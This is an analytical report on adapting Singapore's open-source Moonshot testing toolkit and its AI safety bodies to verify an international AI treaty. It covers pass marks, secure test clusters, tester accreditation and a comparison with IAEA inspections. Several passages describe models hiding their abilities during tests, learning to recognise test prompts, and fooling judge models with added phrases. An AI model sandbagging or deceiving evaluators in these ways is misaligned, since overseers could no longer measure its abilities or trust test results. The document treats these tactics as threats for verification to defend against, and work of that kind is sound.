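Even laboratories that follow the same instructions will get different results. Suppose a model can answer 25% of a large pool of questions, and two laboratories each test it on 300 questions drawn at random. Their scores will usually fall within about seven percentage points of each other, so a gap of five points would be unremarkable. A treaty that didn't allow for this would lead to accusations of cheating over differences caused by chance.

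IMDA's advice to repeat tests and have human experts check the scoring would be usable as it is. The proposed ISO document on testing generative AI might eventually serve the same purpose. Both would need an addition for Case B, because they are written for owners who want to know how an application normally behaves. The parties would have to specify how to switch off a model's safeguards and how much to fine-tune it when looking for hidden abilities.

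### Converting Moonshot into the Case B deployment test

The parties could turn Moonshot's procedure into a treaty test in eight steps.

| Step | From the toolkit | New |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the rule and pass mark | Setting the mark before testing | Agreement between states, with no later change by the tested state |
| 2. Write questions and hold them back | File format for custom questions | Neutral authors, a secret pool and a random draw |
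| 3. Fix the model and the software | The software as a single package | Published hashes of both |
| 4. Load them into the cluster | Local installation and custom connectors | Guards from both sides, no outside connection, local scoring |
| 5. Run the test | Sending questions, recording and scoring replies | Safeguards off, fine-tuning to expose hidden abilities |
| 6. Release one bit | Calculating a total score | A pass-or-fail result with signatures from both sides |
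| 7. Match the result to the deployed model | Connectors to public services | Comparing answers in the cluster, checks at data centres |
| 8. Repeat after changes | Automatic tests after an update | Retests that the state can't skip, and a limit on new attempts |

*The pass mark.* Suppose the parties have a pool of 10,000 questions about the practical work of making a biological weapon. They agree that a model able to answer 20% of them is acceptable and one able to answer 30% is dangerous. They draw 300 questions and fail any model that gets more than 75 right. A model at 20% would then have about a 1% chance of failing, and one at 30% would have about a 3% chance of passing. A model at 25% could pass or fail by chance, so the parties would need to accept some arbitrary results or use a longer test.

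They must also decide how many attempts the model gets. If it answers a question correctly 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of giving at least one correct answer in five attempts. A user who could recognise the right answer would keep asking until the model gave it.

The question writers would publish a hash of the whole question pool before the state submits its model, so that they couldn't later write questions to suit a particular result. Once the state has committed to the model, each side would choose a secret number and publish its hash. They would then reveal the numbers, and the software would use both to select 300 questions, so that neither side could control which ones were chosen.

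The state might worry that questions it can't read are an attempt to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest two protections. The state can see that the only output is "pass" or "fail", and the approved program can let the questions run the model without giving them access to individual weights.

Baker and colleagues propose a cluster in which the inspectors supply and operate the chips, while the state controls everything that leaves the room. The state could search staff on their way out and surround the room with metal to block radio signals.

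Moonshot would have to work there without its usual outside judges. IMDA gives GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as examples of judges, but Case B would cover their developers' models. A model trained to hide its abilities might also trick a judge by adding a phrase to a correct answer that makes the judge mark it wrong. Questions with short, fixed answers avoid this, because a simple program can score them and both sides can read that program. However, these questions would measure practical skill less well.

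Moonshot sends the test questions to the model and counts the correct answers. Its guides cover testing but not training, so the parties would need other software for the fine-tuning.

Moonshot normally reports its result as a grade from A to E and a full record. A grade can carry about 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of five), while "pass" or "fail" carries at most one. The full record reveals far more, since 300 replies of 200 words each would contain 60,000 words of the secret model's output. The grading bands are an optional setting that users write themselves, so reducing five to two should be easy.

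The signed statement would also give the date and the hashes of the model, the software and the question pool. Both sides already know these, so the verdict would be the only new information. The designers would have to watch for accidental leaks. A crash is a third possible result, and if a model takes longer on hard questions, the time of the verdict could reveal something about it. To hide this timing, the cluster could release every verdict at a fixed hour.

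Moonshot's ready-made connectors can be used unchanged to check whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. Inspectors could send ordinary questions to the public service, carry the replies into the cluster and compare them with the tested model's answers to the same questions. The cluster would release a second bit showing whether the answers matched, and the tested model's answers would stay inside. The state could still serve another model to selected users, so inspectors would also have to check the machines in the data centres.

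IMDA built the newer Moonshot to test automatically whenever a developer releases a new model or an update. The bank can switch this off, but under the treaty any change to the model's hash would require a new test. Baker and colleagues also mention testing at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance, which would catch a quickly improving model before it is released.

Repeated testing makes a dangerous model more likely to pass by chance. If each version has a 3% chance of passing and the state submits 20 slightly altered versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. The treaty could combine the scores of closely related versions, or require a state to show what it has changed before it resubmits a failed model.

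Moonshot therefore supplies the easiest part of the test. A competent team could probably write a program in a few weeks to ask 300 questions and count the answers. Guarding the cluster, writing the questions and checking the data centres would take far more work. The better argument for starting with Moonshot is that neither the United States nor China wrote it, and both can read its code.

### Does open code help a cheat prepare?

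A state that has Moonshot's code can see how it words prompts and scores replies, and can practise passing its tests as often as it likes. A model trained on the published prompt templates might learn to recognise a Moonshot test and hide its abilities during it. If the scoring uses a public judge model, the state can also search in private for phrases that make the judge misscore replies.

Closed code would be worse than open code for treaty verification. Each side needs to read the software before trusting it with a secret, just as nuclear inspectors and their hosts can't rely on an instrument that only one of them has examined. Once both sides have read the code, hiding it from the public would do little to stop either of them from cheating.

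Baker and colleagues think the best approach may be to open some details to public scrutiny and keep others confidential. For this test, it is fairly clear that the program should be open and the questions secret. The wording around the questions should also be secret, because it is easy to vary and known wording would make the test easier to recognise.

Scoring is harder to agree on because the inspectors would like to hide the instructions of the judge that grades the model's answers, while the state will want proof that the judge isn't biased against its model. Questions with short, fixed answers avoid most of this dispute. If the parties need a judge, they could approve several and choose one at random after the state submits its model.

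Open code also protects nobody unless people inspect it. The download for Moonshot version 0.4.10 is only 258 kilobytes, so a team from each side could read the program itself. But it needs Python to run, the browser interface needs further software, and the test material comes separately, so the inspectors should remove everything the test doesn't use. The AI Verify Foundation also invites outsiders to contribute connectors, data sets and attack methods. This helps improve a public tool, but a state could use it to plant a flaw. The parties should therefore copy one version, review it and ignore later updates until both have read them. The Apache licence lets them do this without asking Singapore.

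On balance, the case for open code is stronger. Keeping the questions and wording secret can make most of what the state learns from the code useless, but there is no comparable remedy for a program that one side can't inspect.

### Can a tool for chatbots test for dangerous abilities?

Moonshot is designed to test applications, and IMDA describes the first tests in the newer version as meant for applications that answer users' questions. Inspectors would learn nothing about biological weapons from testing whether a chatbot answers questions about Singapore's housing rules correctly. Even the published test set on weapons measures whether a model responds safely, not how much weapons knowledge it contains.

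This objection rules out nearly all of Moonshot's ready-made content for Case B, but not the software, which can send a question about growing a pathogen as easily as one about housing. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between having good tests and being able to run them confidentially. A converted Moonshot would help only with the second.

The objection applies more strongly to the question-and-answer format. Someone building a weapon needs help over weeks, with failed experiments and missing equipment. A model might answer 300 separate questions well and still be of little use to that person, or score badly but be good at working out why an experiment failed. Simulated laboratory tasks would come closer to the real work. The most direct evidence would come from a trial that gives some volunteers the model and others only ordinary sources, then compares how they do on harmless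 laboratory work that needs similar skills. Such a trial can't take place inside a sealed cluster, because the volunteers have to read the model's answers.

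## Which functions of a testing institute could serve treaty verification

The parties to Case B could copy Moonshot without permission, but they would still need an organisation to write the secret questions, run the cluster and decide what a failed test means. Singapore already has professional AI testers. Whether they could work for a treaty depends on the task, because a rival state can check a testing method by reading it but has to rely on an inspector's account of what she saw in a data centre.

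### The foundation and the institute

Two bodies share Singapore's testing work, and IMDA is behind both.

The AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's subsidiary, mainly serves companies. According to its *What's next?*, it had about 200 member organisations after the 2025 pilot. The foundation lists its premier members as IMDA, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, and Resaro sells AI testing.

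The Singapore AI Safety Institute tests models and researches how to test them. According to its *About Us* page, the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, does the technical work together with IMDA, which also develops the policy and deals with foreign governments. The institute doesn't list treaty verification among its areas of work, which are technical testing, cooperation with other countries, and AI's effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

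The host centre received S$50 million from IMDA and Singapore's National Research Foundation for five years from October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. That averages S$10 million (about US$7.7 million) a year, which also has to cover research grants, training and engineering help for companies. At the $250,000 per specialist assumed earlier, a full year's funding would employ about 30 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single AAL-4 audit costs several million dollars a year, so the same annual funding might pay for one or two.

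Neither the institute nor the centre gives a staff number for the AISI in its public description.

### Accrediting the testers

Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported that the programme would begin by the third quarter. It opened slightly late, on 14 October, with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

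The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting AI testing firms. The foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the January Starter Kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and at whether its declared business matches what it can do. The firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. The foundation charges no fee and may introduce accredited firms to possible customers.

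Accreditation lasts 12 months, so the first five firms will have to renew in October 2027. According to AsiaOne, Ng Cher Pong of IMDA said at the launch that accreditation recognises specific competencies. It doesn't entitle firms to test every kind of AI, and it doesn't cover monitoring after the test or reviews of a client's management processes.

This should help a bank that doesn't know which testing firm to hire. Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, told The Straits Times that many testers may just run public test sets or generic attacks against a client's system, which he considers only a starting point.

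A rival state would look more closely at the ties between testers and the body that accredits them. Resaro is a premier member of the foundation, and someone from the firm asked for formal accreditation of testers in the foundation's 2025 pilot. Resaro is now among the first firms to be accredited. Nothing suggests that the foundation favoured it, and in such a young market the same few firms will fill several roles. But a treaty would need to bar inspectors from belonging to the body that accredits them.

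### What Anthropic agreed to

Also on 14 October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and announced a memorandum of understanding with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which oversees IMDA. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*, the company plans technical exchanges with Singapore's AI safety bodies on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. It also plans to share research and data and offer policy expertise as Singapore develops its AI rules.

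The memorandum gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, according to Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. Organisations anywhere, including in Singapore, can apply to use the latest released models to test their own cybersecurity.

Some other testers get more access. When Anthropic announced a similar memorandum with Australia, it said its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes had included early access and sharing technical information. Anthropic is also giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

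Early access matters for Case B because the treaty requires a test before large-scale deployment. Under this memorandum, Singapore's institute might get access to a model only when the public does. It could then test the model as any customer can, but it would learn nothing about models that the company uses only internally.

Singapore's access could still improve. Anthropic is working to bring its most advanced models "on soil" in Singapore but gives no date, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. This presumably means running them in local data centres, where Singapore's laws would apply. None of the reported terms lets the institute examine the machines running the models, the model weights or Anthropic's training records. IMDA also has a memorandum with Microsoft that includes developing a policy framework for trusted access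 to frontier models, TechNode Global reports.

### Eight functions

A treaty organisation would need people to do at least eight jobs. Singapore's bodies already do some of them for other purposes.

| Function | What Singapore has | What a treaty would have to supply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing methods | Testing guides, open software, a proposed ISO document | Rules for testing an owner who may cheat | Usable now |
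| Training and accrediting testers | Workshops and AI TAP | Exams with planted deception, approval by both sides | Usable after a redesign |
| Running joint tests | Tests with several friendly institutes | The rival states' participation | Usable now, as rehearsal |
| Keeping test questions secret | Private prompts in one pilot | Security clearances, secure rooms, penalties for leaks | Possible with new safeguards |
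| Hosting a jointly secured cluster | A possible location | A protected building, guards from both sides, a ban on local searches | A job for the country more than the institute |
| Inspecting data centres | Testers, but no treaty right of entry | A right of entry, hardware engineers, instruments | Needs a treaty body |
| Interviewing staff | Conversations with willing companies | Private interviews, protection of sources | Needs a treaty body |
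| Judging compliance | Advice on setting pass marks | A standard of proof, a body to report to | Needs a treaty body |

### Methods, testers and joint tests

Developing test methods is the easiest function of a testing institute to use for treaty verification, because rival states can check published methods themselves. IMDA's kit for testing agents, for example, is public. IMDA consulted Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the kit, according to The Straits Times. If a rival state finds a gap, such as a missing test that would be awkward for those companies, it can propose a test to fill it.

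Testers' competence is harder to check than documents. AI TAP examines whether a firm can test a client that wants to be tested. A treaty tester also has to cope with a host who is trying to deceive them, so the exam for treaty testers should include deception. The parties could give each candidate ten models, using a coin toss to decide whether to train each one to hide an ability, and pass only candidates who classify at least nine correctly. The chance of passing would be about 1% for a candidate who guesses, 38% for one who is right 80% of the time, and 91% for one who is right 95% of the time.

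Perhaps nobody would pass such an exam today. The testers in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues correctly classified two of the five models, even after the second phase. An honest accreditor might have to announce that no firm qualified, which would be awkward for a programme meant to build a supply of testers.

Singapore's AISI has its most relevant experience in joint tests. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes an exercise that tested whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore co-leads the testing track of the international network that ran it. A later exercise on agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*.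 The institute has also worked with South Korea on data leaks in 12 realistic agent tasks, and with Canada on whether AI judges score answers consistently across languages.

The Canadian work is useful for a treaty because differences in a judge's accuracy between languages can change a test's result. Suppose the Case B test has an English and a Chinese version, and the judge credits 90% of correct answers in English but only 75% in Chinese. In the previous section's example, a model that can answer 30% of the 300 questions is dangerous, and any model credited with more than 75 correct answers fails. On average, the judge would credit this dangerous model with 81 correct answers in English and about 68 in Chinese. The model would usually fail the English version and pass the Chinese one, and a state whose model failed in English would have a fair complaint.

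These exercises bring together institutes that already cooperate. According to UK AISI, the exercise on agents involved the European Commission and eight countries: Britain, France, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The list includes neither the United States nor China. A joint test on a public model would be a simple way to include both, and it would show, before either has to risk revealing secrets, whether their laboratories can get matching results.

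### Secret questions and a shared building

Singapore's AISI used private prompts in the secure-hardware test of Google's Gemini model in August 2026, so it has some practice in keeping test questions secret from a developer. Leaking a question about biological weapons would do more damage than leaking those prompts, and intelligence services would try much harder to get it.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the questions. If 40 people can read the whole pool and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. The treaty body could instead let each of 40 question writers see only their own 250 questions out of 10,000. A leak by one writer would then expose 2.5% of the pool, or an average of seven or eight questions in a 300-question test. Dividing the pool this way takes organisation more than AI expertise. It also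 requires security clearances that both sides accept, which a university research centre cannot grant.

Singapore could presumably provide the building and electricity for the cluster, since a test site with 1,000 chips would draw about one megawatt at the kilowatt per chip assumed earlier. Using a third country also means that neither side has to test its model on the other's territory. But both would have to send their most valuable files to a site where a third government controls the surrounding area.

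Singapore would therefore have to promise that its police and intelligence services would stay out, much as a host country does for an embassy. If the chips came from the United States, the US government would have to approve the export and promise not to cut off spare parts after an unwelcome result. Governments would have to make these commitments without needing the AISI, although its staff might help run the tests inside.

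### Inspectors, witnesses and verdicts

Inspecting a data centre requires different skills from testing a model. Inspectors have to count chips, read serial numbers, look for unexpected cables and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring devices. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would need to check about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of the chips. If each check took ten minutes, that would be 50 hours of work.

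The time required is manageable, but verification also requires access. The AI Verify Foundation confirms that companies in Singapore's testing sandbox can ask for regulators to be kept out, which is sensible for a programme that wants volunteers. A treaty would need a rule that companies cannot keep regulators out, backed by a law in each member state, because Singapore has no authority over a building in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

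The same limit applies to interviews. A good tester talks to a client's engineers, who usually have no reason to fear the tester. An engineer who reveals a secret government run could lose her job or go to prison. Inspectors would need to interview her alone, and to interview enough of her colleagues that the meeting didn't single her out. They might also need to get her family out of the country. Singapore could offer her asylum, but that would be a decision for its government, and granting it could damage relations with the state she accused.

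Judging compliance is the function furthest from what Singapore's bodies do now. IMDA lets each company choose its own pass mark, and the AI Verify Foundation tells companies that hire an accredited tester that they remain responsible for accepting the risks. Both bodies have deliberately left the verdict to the client, which in Case B would be the party suspected of non-compliance.

Inspectors who found 10% of a facility's chip-hours unexplained would need to know how much doubt justifies an accusation, whom to tell, and how the accused state could reply. Governments can settle all three in a treaty, but only if they do so before the first dispute.

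### Would a rival state believe the institute?

Singapore's bodies promote AI adoption, depend on voluntary access and have ties to developers. These traits don't all damage their credibility equally, though a sceptic could say that no rival state can believe an institute with all three.

*Promotion.* The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives as its first reason for the 2025 pilot that generative AI can do a great deal of good if organisations adopt it at scale. Ng said in October that IMDA's new initiatives were meant to help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence. A testing body that wants adoption has reason to find faults early, because a bank whose assistant leaks addresses may give up on AI altogether. The goal conflicts with honest testing mainly when an accurate result would keep a popular model off the market, as a failed test in Case B would.

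A company that gives a testing institute voluntary access can withdraw it after an embarrassing report, so the institute may become cautious without being told to. The institute also sees only what the company chooses to show, so even an honest one can't say much about the rest. Voluntary access is the most serious of the three problems today, but also the one a treaty could fix most directly, by giving inspectors a right of entry.

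Singapore's government has a financial tie to the AI developer Anthropic through GIC, the sovereign wealth fund that invests government reserves. GIC first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, as part of a US$13 billion funding round. In February 2026 it led a US$30 billion round, according to The Straits Times, which doesn't give the size of GIC's stake.

If GIC owned 0.5% of Anthropic (an invented figure), the stake would be worth $10 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that the company might reach when it goes public. A failed treaty test that reduced Anthropic's value by 5% would cost GIC $500 million, about 65 times the Digital Trust Centre's average yearly grant. Beijing could doubt the institute's impartiality simply because the government behind it stood to lose that much, even without evidence that anyone at GIC had ever spoken to the institute.

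Singapore's government is also an Anthropic customer. More than 1,500 people at its technology agency use Anthropic's programming tool, and GIC is rolling out Claude to its own staff. The ministry that signed the memorandum with Anthropic also has agreements with Google and OpenAI, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. The AI Verify Foundation lists two Chinese organisations, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba's research arm, Damo Academy, among the partners that helped to launch Moonshot. On the whole, though, Singapore's ties lean towards America. No Chinese company is a premier member of the foundation, and Singapore has joined an American-led agreement on AI supply-chain security.

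Even so, the sceptic's conclusion is too strong, because a clean report from an institute that Beijing only partly trusts would still be some evidence of compliance. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that an American developer has broken the treaty. Suppose also that an honest institute would catch 90% of breaches and never raise a false alarm. If Beijing trusted the institute completely, a clean report would lower its suspicion from 20% to about 2.4%. If it thought there was a 30% chance that the institute would cover up a breach it had found, the same report would lower its suspicion only to about 8.5%.

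Beijing would probably believe a bad report about Anthropic from Singapore more readily than a clean one, since a bad report would go against Singapore's financial interest. This doesn't help much with a treaty, because if most states comply, most reports will be clean, and those are the reports that other states need to find convincing.

The argument is therefore a strong objection to letting Singapore alone decide whether an American company has complied, but a weak objection to using Singapore's methods, because a rival can test those for itself.

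### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

The IAEA is a precedent for combining promotion with inspection. Its statutory role includes promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and it has also inspected nuclear sites for decades. Promotion even helps with inspection, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive support for their access to civilian nuclear technology. A future AI treaty might similarly offer chips or models to states that let inspectors in.

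But the IAEA has powers that no AISI has. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. This agreement gives inspectors a legal right to visit declared nuclear sites, and a state that blocks them violates the agreement. If the agency can't confirm that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, its board of 35 governments can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency's staff may not take instructions from any government, and its member states fund it jointly.

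In 1993 North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors into two sites that they suspected of holding nuclear waste. The IAEA's board treated the refusal as part of the case against North Korea and reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors' powers didn't stop North Korea from later building nuclear weapons, but they did give other states warning. If a company refused an AISI access, the AISI could only note that the company had declined to take part.

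The IAEA also gained some of its powers only after a failure. Until 1991, its inspectors regularly visited declared sites in Iraq while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, at some sites with only two hours' notice. The protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The comparison answers the complaint about promotion quite well, but not the other two. The IAEA doesn't need invitations once a safeguards agreement is in force, and it doesn't belong to a government with a large investment in a company that builds reactors.

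It is also less encouraging for the United States and China. As recognised nuclear powers, they don't have to accept the inspections that other states do. Instead, they have voluntary agreements with the IAEA, under which they list the civilian facilities that the agency may choose to inspect. Under Case B, they would be asked to accept AI inspections on terms they have never accepted for nuclear inspections.

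### National institutes and an international body

There appears to be no published plan to turn Singapore's AISI into a treaty inspectorate. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan instead told the United Nations in September that countries need common rules, testing standards and potentially a new institution to manage AI's risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has also called for an independent global body to govern AI.

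The British and Singaporean institutes already take part in verification research through the secure-hardware pilots. They could next test trial versions of the jointly secured cluster by attacking them, or compare methods for eliciting models' hidden capabilities. Other governments could repeat this work so they wouldn't have to trust the first institute's results.

If governments create an inspectorate, national institutes could lend it staff. A tester from Singapore would have to stop reporting to IMDA while she worked there, and the inspectorate would have to pay her salary. It could also keep her off cases involving Anthropic while GIC owns shares in the company. The IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors, and the parties to Case B would probably insist on the same right. They would also need to limit that right, because a state could otherwise block inspection by rejecting every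 competent inspector.
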